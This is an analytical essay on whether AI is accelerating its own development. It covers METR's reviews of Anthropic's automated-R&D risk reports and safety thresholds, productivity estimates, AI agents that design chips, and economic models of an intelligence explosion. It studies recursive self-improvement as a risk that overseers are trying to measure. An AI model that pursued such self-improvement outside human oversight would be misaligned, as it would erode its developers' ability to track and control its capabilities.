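The 80% applies only to the increase in speed. In the invented example, the pace rose from 12 points a year to 23, an increase of 11. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, it added about 9 points, and without it the company would now be gaining about 14 points a year. On this simple reading, AI makes the company about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and other changes account for the rest of the speedup. The effect would be larger if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the old pace would then include some of its work.

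METR heard that AI speeds up its developers' research mainly by assisting staff, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and wasn't confident in its final view.

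### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

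One extreme answer can distort the average in a poll like this. If nine people answer 3 and one answers 93, the average is 12. The question is also hard to answer accurately because people with a fast assistant take on different work. A researcher might produce twelve charts in the time one used to take, but without AI would have made only the two that mattered. People can also misjudge the effect on familiar tasks. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at estimating the effect.

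Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain more strictly. Anthropic would have to find its present situation no better or worse than having no AI help but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would mean that each employee did more than two weeks' work every day.

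Cotra nevertheless argues that something close to this may be happening. Her calculation starts from METR's doubling and works backwards.

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of normal growth, and compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
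2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. A speedup of 2 to 3 therefore needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour as time goes on. Cotra arrives at a gain of perhaps 10 times.

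This is near the 12 that staff reported, and she finds the match surprisingly good. She also calls the estimate very uncertain. Its second step depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experiments. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast and labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required gain in labour is about 3.7 times. If experiments matter more and the exponent is 0.3, it is about 21 times. Because the result can fall almost anywhere from 4 to 21, it does little to confirm the poll's figure of 12. The calculation does show that the poll and METR's estimate are compatible, because a huge gain in labour may only double progress when compute stays scarce.

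Counting code avoids the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that each line of this code was as good and as concise as before, and found that coding agents alone gave researchers a gain of more than 2 times in every economic model he tried. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

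Readers of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong focused on the work researchers do besides coding. Suppose a researcher spent half the day coding and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only double the time spent on other work, and so could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that most of the extra code was wasted, or that the proportions aren't fixed. One commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

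### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D as of August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overrate what models contribute.

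Such a rapid rise is striking even if the level is wrong, but the share doesn't convert directly into speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while people did the other 74% at the old pace, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Claude would also have to help a lot with the work that people still lead. This fits what METR heard about AI acting mainly as an assistant.

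An AI system that can lead a project may still not produce research that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic's staff now use stronger models. But the agents failed after the programming was finished, in a part of research that the code counts don't measure.

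### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

During 2026, Anthropic described its pace as increasingly close to the threshold, and METR repeatedly questioned how the company had reached its conclusions. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the danger of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. In May, METR judged that the argument did not support this conclusion. It said that the central staff survey was too small, that the questions were badly framed and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because later evidence showed that the model couldn't do the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also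 cites as evidence some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Benzinga (2026) reports that in the next risk report, in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR saw a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also found an overall acceleration above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

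In September, Anthropic said that it had found no sustained doubling. The estimates on record by November were as follows.

| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, November, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
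| METR, November, all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR published its judgement of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as its main study. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

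That same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR judges overall that progress has doubled and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and the policy requires only a plausible link to AI. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed.

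The case against Cotra's reading depends mostly on the baseline. The policy compares the present pace with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average for March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained pace in the invented example had been 14 points a year instead of 12, the present 23 would be only 1.6 times as fast. But if AI was already contributing much during METR's baseline period, the present pace should be compared with an earlier and perhaps slower one, and Anthropic may have passed a ratio of 2 some time ago. The published figures aren't enough to settle this. Cotra's reading seems at least as natural as Anthropic's, mainly because a company that says it may reach a threshold "imminently" comes close to expecting it.

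Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on 5 November in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it stands in relation to its policy.

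## Redesigning hardware, alone and together with software

If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic doubled its pace mainly through better software, on chips that people had designed. To pass the hardware test, a system would have to redesign the chips. A chip design has to go through seven steps before software can run on the chip, and only the first four are done on a computer.

### The steps from an idea to a running chip

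| Step | What it involves | What AI did by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Decide what the chip must do, how fast and at what cost in power and area | Helped: people set the goals, and some agents filled in the details |
| Write the logic | Describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog | Did it, for small and medium designs |
| Lay it out | Turn the logic into gates, then place and wire them | Did it, by operating conventional design software |
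| Verify | Search for errors by simulation and proof | Did most of it in experiments, with people reviewing |
| Manufacture | Print the circuits on silicon | Design agents played no part |
| Install | Package the chips and put them in working machines | Design agents played no part |
| Run | Move the AI system onto the new chips | Helped, by writing fast low-level code |

The first row matters most for the test. According to *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Tom's Hardware), human engineers still define architectures and make the fundamental decisions about what a chip does and how it works.

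Before tape-out, when they send a finished layout to the factory, engineers often test the logic on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a ready-made chip whose cells and connections they can reconfigure by loading a file. An FPGA runs the new logic in hardware, though more slowly than a purpose-built chip would. Whether reloading one counts as redesigning hardware is debatable. A strict examiner would probably call it a change of software, because the transistors stay where they are.

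### Thompson's evolved circuit

The best-known early experiment in automatic hardware design used an FPGA. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit used 100 of the FPGA's cells and had no clock. This made the task hard, because the cells react within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

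Thompson began with 50 random settings of the cells. A computer loaded each setting onto the physical chip, played the tones and scored how well the output distinguished them. It then combined the better settings, made a few random changes, and repeated the process for several thousand generations. The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly, but nobody could fully explain how. Some of its cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably acted through a physical side effect, such as a disturbance in the power supply.

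The circuit had adapted to one patch of one chip. It worked less well when Thompson moved it to another patch, and it was sensitive to temperature. The experiment also falls well short of the hardware test, because the evolutionary program ran on an ordinary computer and the resulting circuit improved neither of them. But Thompson measured every candidate on a real chip. Modern design agents can rarely do that, and their designs may work in simulation but perform worse once built.

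### AlphaChip and the argument over its baselines

Google's AlphaChip handles part of the layout step, and Google has used it on the chips that train its own models. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). A chip block contains large components, mostly memories, and many tiny logic cells. Badly placed memories lead to long wires, which slow signals and waste power.

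AlphaChip's neural network places the large components on a grid one at a time, and a conventional method then fills in the small cells. The program scores the finished layout by its estimated wire length, crowding of wires and density, then adjusts the network's weights to make good layouts more likely. The network trains on other blocks before it starts on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. SVDaily's *Ricursive Intelligence Scores $400 Million Series A* (2026) reports that it has been used for four generations of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

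Critics doubted that Google's method beat the ones engineers already had. In 2022, a group inside Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee argued in a paper that the original comparison had used weak baselines. One stronger baseline was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that moves components at random and keeps the moves that help, along with some that hurt, though fewer over time. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Google's method at UC San Diego. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, they found that simulated annealing and a commercial tool generally did better on public test designs, and that Google's process had used starting positions from a commercial tool. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, made a similar case in 2024.

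Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said the San Diego team had not first trained the network on other blocks, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested on outdated kinds of chip. They denied that the starting positions explained the results. After a review, *Nature* let the paper stand and published an addendum.

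The objection about practice is strong, because learning from earlier blocks is the main thing AlphaChip is supposed to add. Google's best evidence is that its engineers kept using the layouts in real products. This suggests that AlphaChip is useful, but outsiders can't inspect those chips or see what simulated annealing would have done with the same blocks and computing time. An independent trial on modern designs, with full training and strong baselines, would settle far more than either side's published results do.

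Even by Google's account, AlphaChip improves only one step of chip design, the layout. People decide what the chip should do and write its logic, and a better layout doesn't make AlphaChip's network better at placing the next block.

### Processors designed by agents

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) distinguishes neural networks that help solve individual design problems, like AlphaChip, from agents that operate a whole sequence of design tools. These agents have improved quickly. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a system with one agent for verification, another for physical layout and a third that fits the design into a standard frame for open-source manufacturing programmes.

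By March 2026, a single system could carry out every step of chip design from specification to layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent 219 words of requirements for a simple processor, along with manuals and a reference simulator. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the logic and tested each part separately. It then ran test programs on the whole processor and compared every result with the simulator's. When the two disagreed, it traced the signals back to the fault. In one case, it found that the processor was still running instructions it should have discarded after a jump.

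After 12 hours, the agent had a complete layout, called VerCore, that ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, a little below the requested 1.6 GHz. It was roughly as fast as a budget Intel laptop chip from 2011. The agent sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. But the parts of a circuit all work at the same time, so its speed depends on the slowest path between two storage points. Timing reports from the design tools eventually led the agent to correct such mistakes. The requirements also had to be very precise. When Krishna and colleagues left out a limit on average clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor.

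Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that VerCore existed only in simulation. Its layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Some people in the industry also suspected that the language models had seen similar open-source processors in training.

The next project is harder to explain away in the same way. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an agent with newer models received a mathematical paper on compressing a language model's working memory and a brief of about a page. In 80 hours, it designed an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for running neural networks) with the compression built into its circuits. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for the method. The agent laid the design out for an FPGA and checked it against a small language model in simulation. Only one test covered all the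 model's layers, and a shortage of servers limited it to a context of 64 fragments of text, about a paragraph.

### A faster processor and a misleading measure

*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that improved BOOM, an open-source processor that teams at Berkeley had developed for over a decade. In each round, four agents each studied one part of the processor and proposed a change. Other agents wrote the changes into the design and fixed any bugs. The system then tested the result on 128 excerpts from a standard set of programs, in an environment that the agents could not alter. Every few rounds, another agent combined designs from different lines of descent.

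A processor's speed is the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. At first, the agents tried to increase only instructions per cycle. The best design from this phase completed 74% more instructions per cycle, but its slowest path, which limits clock speed, had become 2.5 times as long. It would have been about 30% slower than the original (1.74/2.5 ≈ 0.70). The researchers then changed the goal to total speed. The final design, BLOOM, completed 85% more instructions per cycle with a clock 27% faster, which made it 2.34 times as fast overall.

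One of the subtle faults the agents found was that separate memory banks labelled their requests with the same number, which made the memory model handle them one after another. Giving the banks different labels cut the time spent on the affected delays by 7% to 32%, depending on the program. The ideas behind BLOOM's changes came from earlier research on processors, but most of the work in this kind of engineering is fitting dozens of such ideas together in a working design.

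The gain depended partly on the manufacturing process. The agents had received timing reports for an open 130-nanometre process, which is decades old. When the researchers tried BLOOM with a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's. If the other gains carried over, BLOOM would be about 1.6 times as fast as the original on the newer process (1.85/1.14), instead of 2.34 times. Giving agents timing reports from that process is the obvious remedy, but manufacturers' confidentiality agreements forbid it. A design agent at a chip company might not face this restriction.

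Short tests can mislead too. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had agents develop a simple processor into a much more complex one, and ran candidates on a physical FPGA board at the University of Tokyo. With one change, the processor finished a test of 10 repetitions sooner but took 10% longer over 8,000. It was faster until repetition 238, when its load predictor entered a state it could not leave. The board revealed the slowdown more than three hours before a full simulation confirmed it. The finished processor did 12% more work per clock cycle than the best published open-source design of its kind in their comparison, but used more than twice as many logic cells.

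Companies have made bolder claims with less published detail. In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. A version called Redwood Nano runs language-model calculations on an FPGA, but *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) describes the project as still "a prototype and a projection." Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture, followed in November. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that its performance per watt was 4.59 times that of a simple processor in tests before manufacture. The ratio fell to 3.83 on 15 programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, so tuning accounted for some of the 4.59 figure.

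| Design | What people supplied | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219 words of requirements | Layout and simulation |
| Compression accelerator | A page of instructions and a published method | FPGA layout and simulation |
| BLOOM | A mature processor, the design loop and help with a few bugs | Simulation of full-length programs |
| Tokyo processor | Goals, suggestions and approval | Running on an FPGA |
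| Redwood | The architecture | Small version running on an FPGA |

None of these projects had reported a manufactured chip by late November 2026. Earlier systems that relied more on people had come closer to manufacture. Itoh and Kadomoto mention ChatCPU, a 2024 platform whose developers reported a tape-out.

The designs also fail to meet a central requirement of the hardware test, that the system must run on the hardware it redesigns. VerCore, BLOOM and the Tokyo processor are general-purpose processors, whereas most of a large language model's computation runs on specialised chips. The two accelerators are closer because they are made for language models, but the models that design chips are far too big to run on them.

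### Companies founded to close the loop

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence to build the missing connection. At its launch, the company said that AI models would design chips and those chips would train better models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Within about two months, it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted at the time that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks, so investors were mostly relying on the founders' record.

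Ricursive's method extends AlphaChip's. Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each separately, but Ricursive optimises the whole chip at once, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Goldie expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years and argues that data centres alone can't meet it. She also thinks that if designing a chip took a week, companies could afford specialised chips for many more purposes. But etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that the company's work begins only after the specification, architecture, logic and main verification are finished. On that description, it covers a smaller part of the design process than the Berkeley agents.

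In November 2026, Ricursive released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the model it uses for chip design. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports the company's own results, in which Ripple-65B narrowly beat much larger American open models on a test of multi-step programming. These results are evidence that the model is good at programming, but they don't show how good Ricursive's chips are.

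Synopsys, an established supplier of chip design software, also plans to make a platform with seven specialised design agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Chip companies already depend on Synopsys's software, so agents may reach ordinary engineering teams sooner through Synopsys than through a startup.

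### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the closest example to the combined test, an agent that works in a cycle to improve pieces of code. These include code that trains the Gemini models it runs on and a circuit for the TPUs that Google builds for AI. The agent does not design whole chips or whole models.

1. People describe the problem, supply a program that already solves it, perhaps badly, and write an evaluator that scores any proposed solution.
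2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Two Gemini models propose changes. The faster model tries many ideas, and the more powerful one makes fewer but better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs each new program, checks that it is correct and scores it.
5. Good programs go into the database and become starting points for later proposals. The database also keeps some variety, so that one early success doesn't take over the search.

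Training a network consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers. A chip's fast memory holds only a small part of such a table, so the program has to split the work into pieces, and a poor split leaves the chip idle while data loads. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split one of these multiplications, which made that part of the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reduced the tuning of such code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

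If making a piece of code 23% faster saves 1% of training time, that code took up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%. Larger gains would have to come from many parts of the training process. If each new generation of the model cut training time by only another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

The hardware change was smaller in scope. AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit used to multiply tables of numbers, removing some unneeded bits. After checks that the new circuit still gave correct results, Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. The announcement gave no figure for the saving. According to a daily.dev summary of a later update, AlphaEvolve has since moved from pilot projects into production use and optimised circuits for the next generation of TPUs.

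A separate improvement to scheduling in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This frees machines for other work, which might include training, without adding chips or changing any model.

So the same agent has improved the software that trains its own models and the hardware that future versions may use. No other published system has affected both. This may not pass the combined test, which requires each change to build on the other, because neither the faster multiplication nor the better circuit led to the other. The two would become linked if a Gemini model trained on the new TPUs found further improvements that its predecessor could not, but Google DeepMind has not published a measurement of this.

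People also carried out most of the steps. They chose which code and circuit to work on and wrote the evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) both describe the user as providing the evaluator. This can be by far the hardest part. In the projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) examines, experts worked for many months to find which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. After the search, Google's engineers put the circuit into the chip, factories made it, and researchers decided how to train the next Gemini and whether AlphaEvolve should use it.

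The new circuit also produces the same outputs as the old one, so any gain in intelligence would come later and indirectly, if Google uses the saved chip area or power for more computation and trains a better model with it.

### Why hardware is slower

The Darwin Gödel Machine could try 80 new agents in a run that cost about $22,000. Testing 80 chip designs by manufacturing each one would be far too expensive. Factories print a chip's circuits using stencils called masks, and Krishna and colleagues estimate that the masks for one leading-edge chip cost over $30 million. Masks for 80 designs would therefore cost over $2.4 billion, not including the cost of making the chips.

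The price also means that designers have to work more carefully. A company can withdraw a faulty program within minutes, but fixing a finished chip may require new masks and another production run, unless engineers can work around the fault in software. Verification therefore often takes more than half the budget of a new design. Agents can run more simulations than people, but the finished chip may behave differently from the simulations, and somebody has to decide when to risk the money. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck in their own projects.

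They estimate that bringing a leading-edge chip to market usually costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. They think agents could cut the time to tape-out to between three and six months. The later steps are much harder to shorten. A leading-edge factory builds a chip in layers through many hundreds of operations, which usually takes several months. The finished chips then need to be tested, packaged and installed.

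Suppose a chip takes 24 months to reach tape-out and another 12 months before it is running in quantity. If agents cut the first stage to four months, the total falls from 36 months to 16, a speedup of 2.25 times. Even if they could finish the design instantly, the chip would still take 12 months, so faster design alone could make the process at most three times as fast. At the 41 hours per round it needed in its later phase, the Berkeley system could complete about 200 more rounds of design in those 12 months, all without data on how well the first chip had turned out.

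A new chip also has to replace or join a large stock of old ones. If it does twice as much work as the old chips but replaces only a tenth of them, a company's total capacity rises by 10%. Making it in larger numbers may require a new factory, which typically takes years and many billions of dollars to build. The factory needs equipment that few firms can supply. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, so an AI system with a better design would still have to wait for those machines, as other customers do.

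*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a better model can contribute to the research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Hardware can still matter a great deal over a decade, and a chip already in production can arrive at any time, but hardware can't provide the quick succession of improvements that makes software loops worrying.

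### Robots that rebuild their own bodies

For a robot, "redesigning its own hardware" can mean changing its body. In a 2015 experiment by Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, a robot arm built small moving robots out of cubes, measured how far they travelled and based the next generation on the best ones. After ten generations, the fastest robot moved about twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation. The arm itself did not change. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University built robots from magnetic bars that could attach more bars to themselves. A pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster.

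A faster robot is not necessarily more intelligent. An examiner could check by running the same control program in the old and new bodies and giving both some problems that need no movement. If the scores match, the new body has extended the robot's physical abilities without changing its reasoning. In most robots, the legs are also not part of the machinery that runs the program, so the hardware test wouldn't count redesigning them.

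A better body could still lead to greater intelligence indirectly. Sharper sensors would give a robot more to learn from, and better hands would let it carry out experiments. The hands might matter most in a chip factory or a data centre, where people still do the work that design agents can't.

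## Whether passing the tests leads to an intelligence explosion

The imaginary coding agent that spent a weekend rewriting its scaffold passed a loose version of the software test, but its second weekend added only three correct answers out of 500. Even a system that passed the test every weekend might not cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement would also have to make the next one come sooner. If each rewrite made the system 10% better and took as long to find as the one before, the system would improve at a steady rate.

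### A model of accelerating research

Several recent analyses start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software. A convenient measure is efficiency, so that A doubles when a new method can train an equally good model with half the computation. Let L be the amount of research labour. The model is:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

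Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows. Industries have avoided this by increasing their research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from fields ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that steady growth takes ever more research.

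Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Researchers usually compare λ and β with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up as the software gets better for as long as r stays above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

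Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. A small difference between the exponents then has a large effect over time.

| Doubling | Months if λ − β = 0.2 | Months if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 41.8 |

In the middle column, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last, because 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take about 93 months in total (12/(1 − 2^(−0.2))). In the right-hand column, each doubling takes about 115% as long as the last. The software still improves without limit, but the tenth doubling takes three and a half years.

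Even in the accelerating case, progress would become ten times as fast as at the start only after about 83 of the 93 months. So an r above 1 doesn't guarantee progress fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. The speed also depends on the length of the first doubling and the gap between λ and β.

### Why the acceleration has to end

Taken literally, the middle column implies infinitely good software in under eight years. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he compares such a model to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well but fails once the process reaches a limit. An accelerating curve could likewise fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of abilities.

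Chan and colleagues give several reasons why it must fail eventually. Chip speeds are limited, researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and r has to fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Economists have tested these models mainly against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the models work at rates a hundred times higher.

Ord adds a reason that applies well before any physical limit. Each trip round the feedback loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and a curve can become vertical only if that time shrinks towards zero. Suppose a generation always takes at least three months. After a year, there have been at most four generations, each with a finite gain, so quality is still finite however large the gains are. If the four gains were factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, software would be about 33,000 times better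 by the end of the year.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord's simplest example is a growth rate equal to the natural logarithm of A. Starting from 2, A reaches about 168 after two units of time and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every moment. The distinction matters less in practice than in mathematics, since both kinds of growth could compress years of progress into months.

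### What historical data suggest about r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r from an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. However, the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third excludes values below 1.

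Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent gains in training efficiency. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This would be an intelligence explosion if r stayed at this level and nothing else slowed progress.

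The value of λ looks suspicious. An exponent of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones's theory caps λ at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, β is about 0.72 and the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.28. Progress still accelerates, but reaching ten times the original pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

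A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some advances attributed to research may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a large advantage when trained with a lot of compute but a fairly small one when trained with little. If compute stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates.

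The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements to finished models, such as further training or a better scaffold. Counting authors is a crude measure of labour and could bias the result in either direction.

It is also unclear what A should measure. The estimates use the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a finished model. Ord points out that the standard model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because it increases the number of researchers without making them cleverer. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since a system could also work on raising its own intelligence. That seems fair, because an exceptional researcher might have ideas that even a million mediocre researchers would never have.

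### Computing power for experiments

The AI workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion fragments of text a day. A model produces about 500,000 fragments on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure might be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's.

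Those 20 million researchers would need to test their ideas, and testing uses chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. If experiments are essential, adding researchers without adding chips would soon stop helping much.

Economists often describe two inputs that need each other with this formula:

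pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and K is compute for experiments, both relative to today's levels. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other, and negative values mean that a shortage of either holds back progress. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a value of −0.2 implies that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves (½)^(−5) = 32 if the two inputs have equal weight. With a thousand times today's labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast.

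The maximum depends heavily on ρ. It would be 4 if ρ were −0.5, and over 1,000 if ρ were −0.1. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate ρ from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even a maximum of 30 would hardly rule out an explosion, because a year's progress at the old pace would then take about 12 days.

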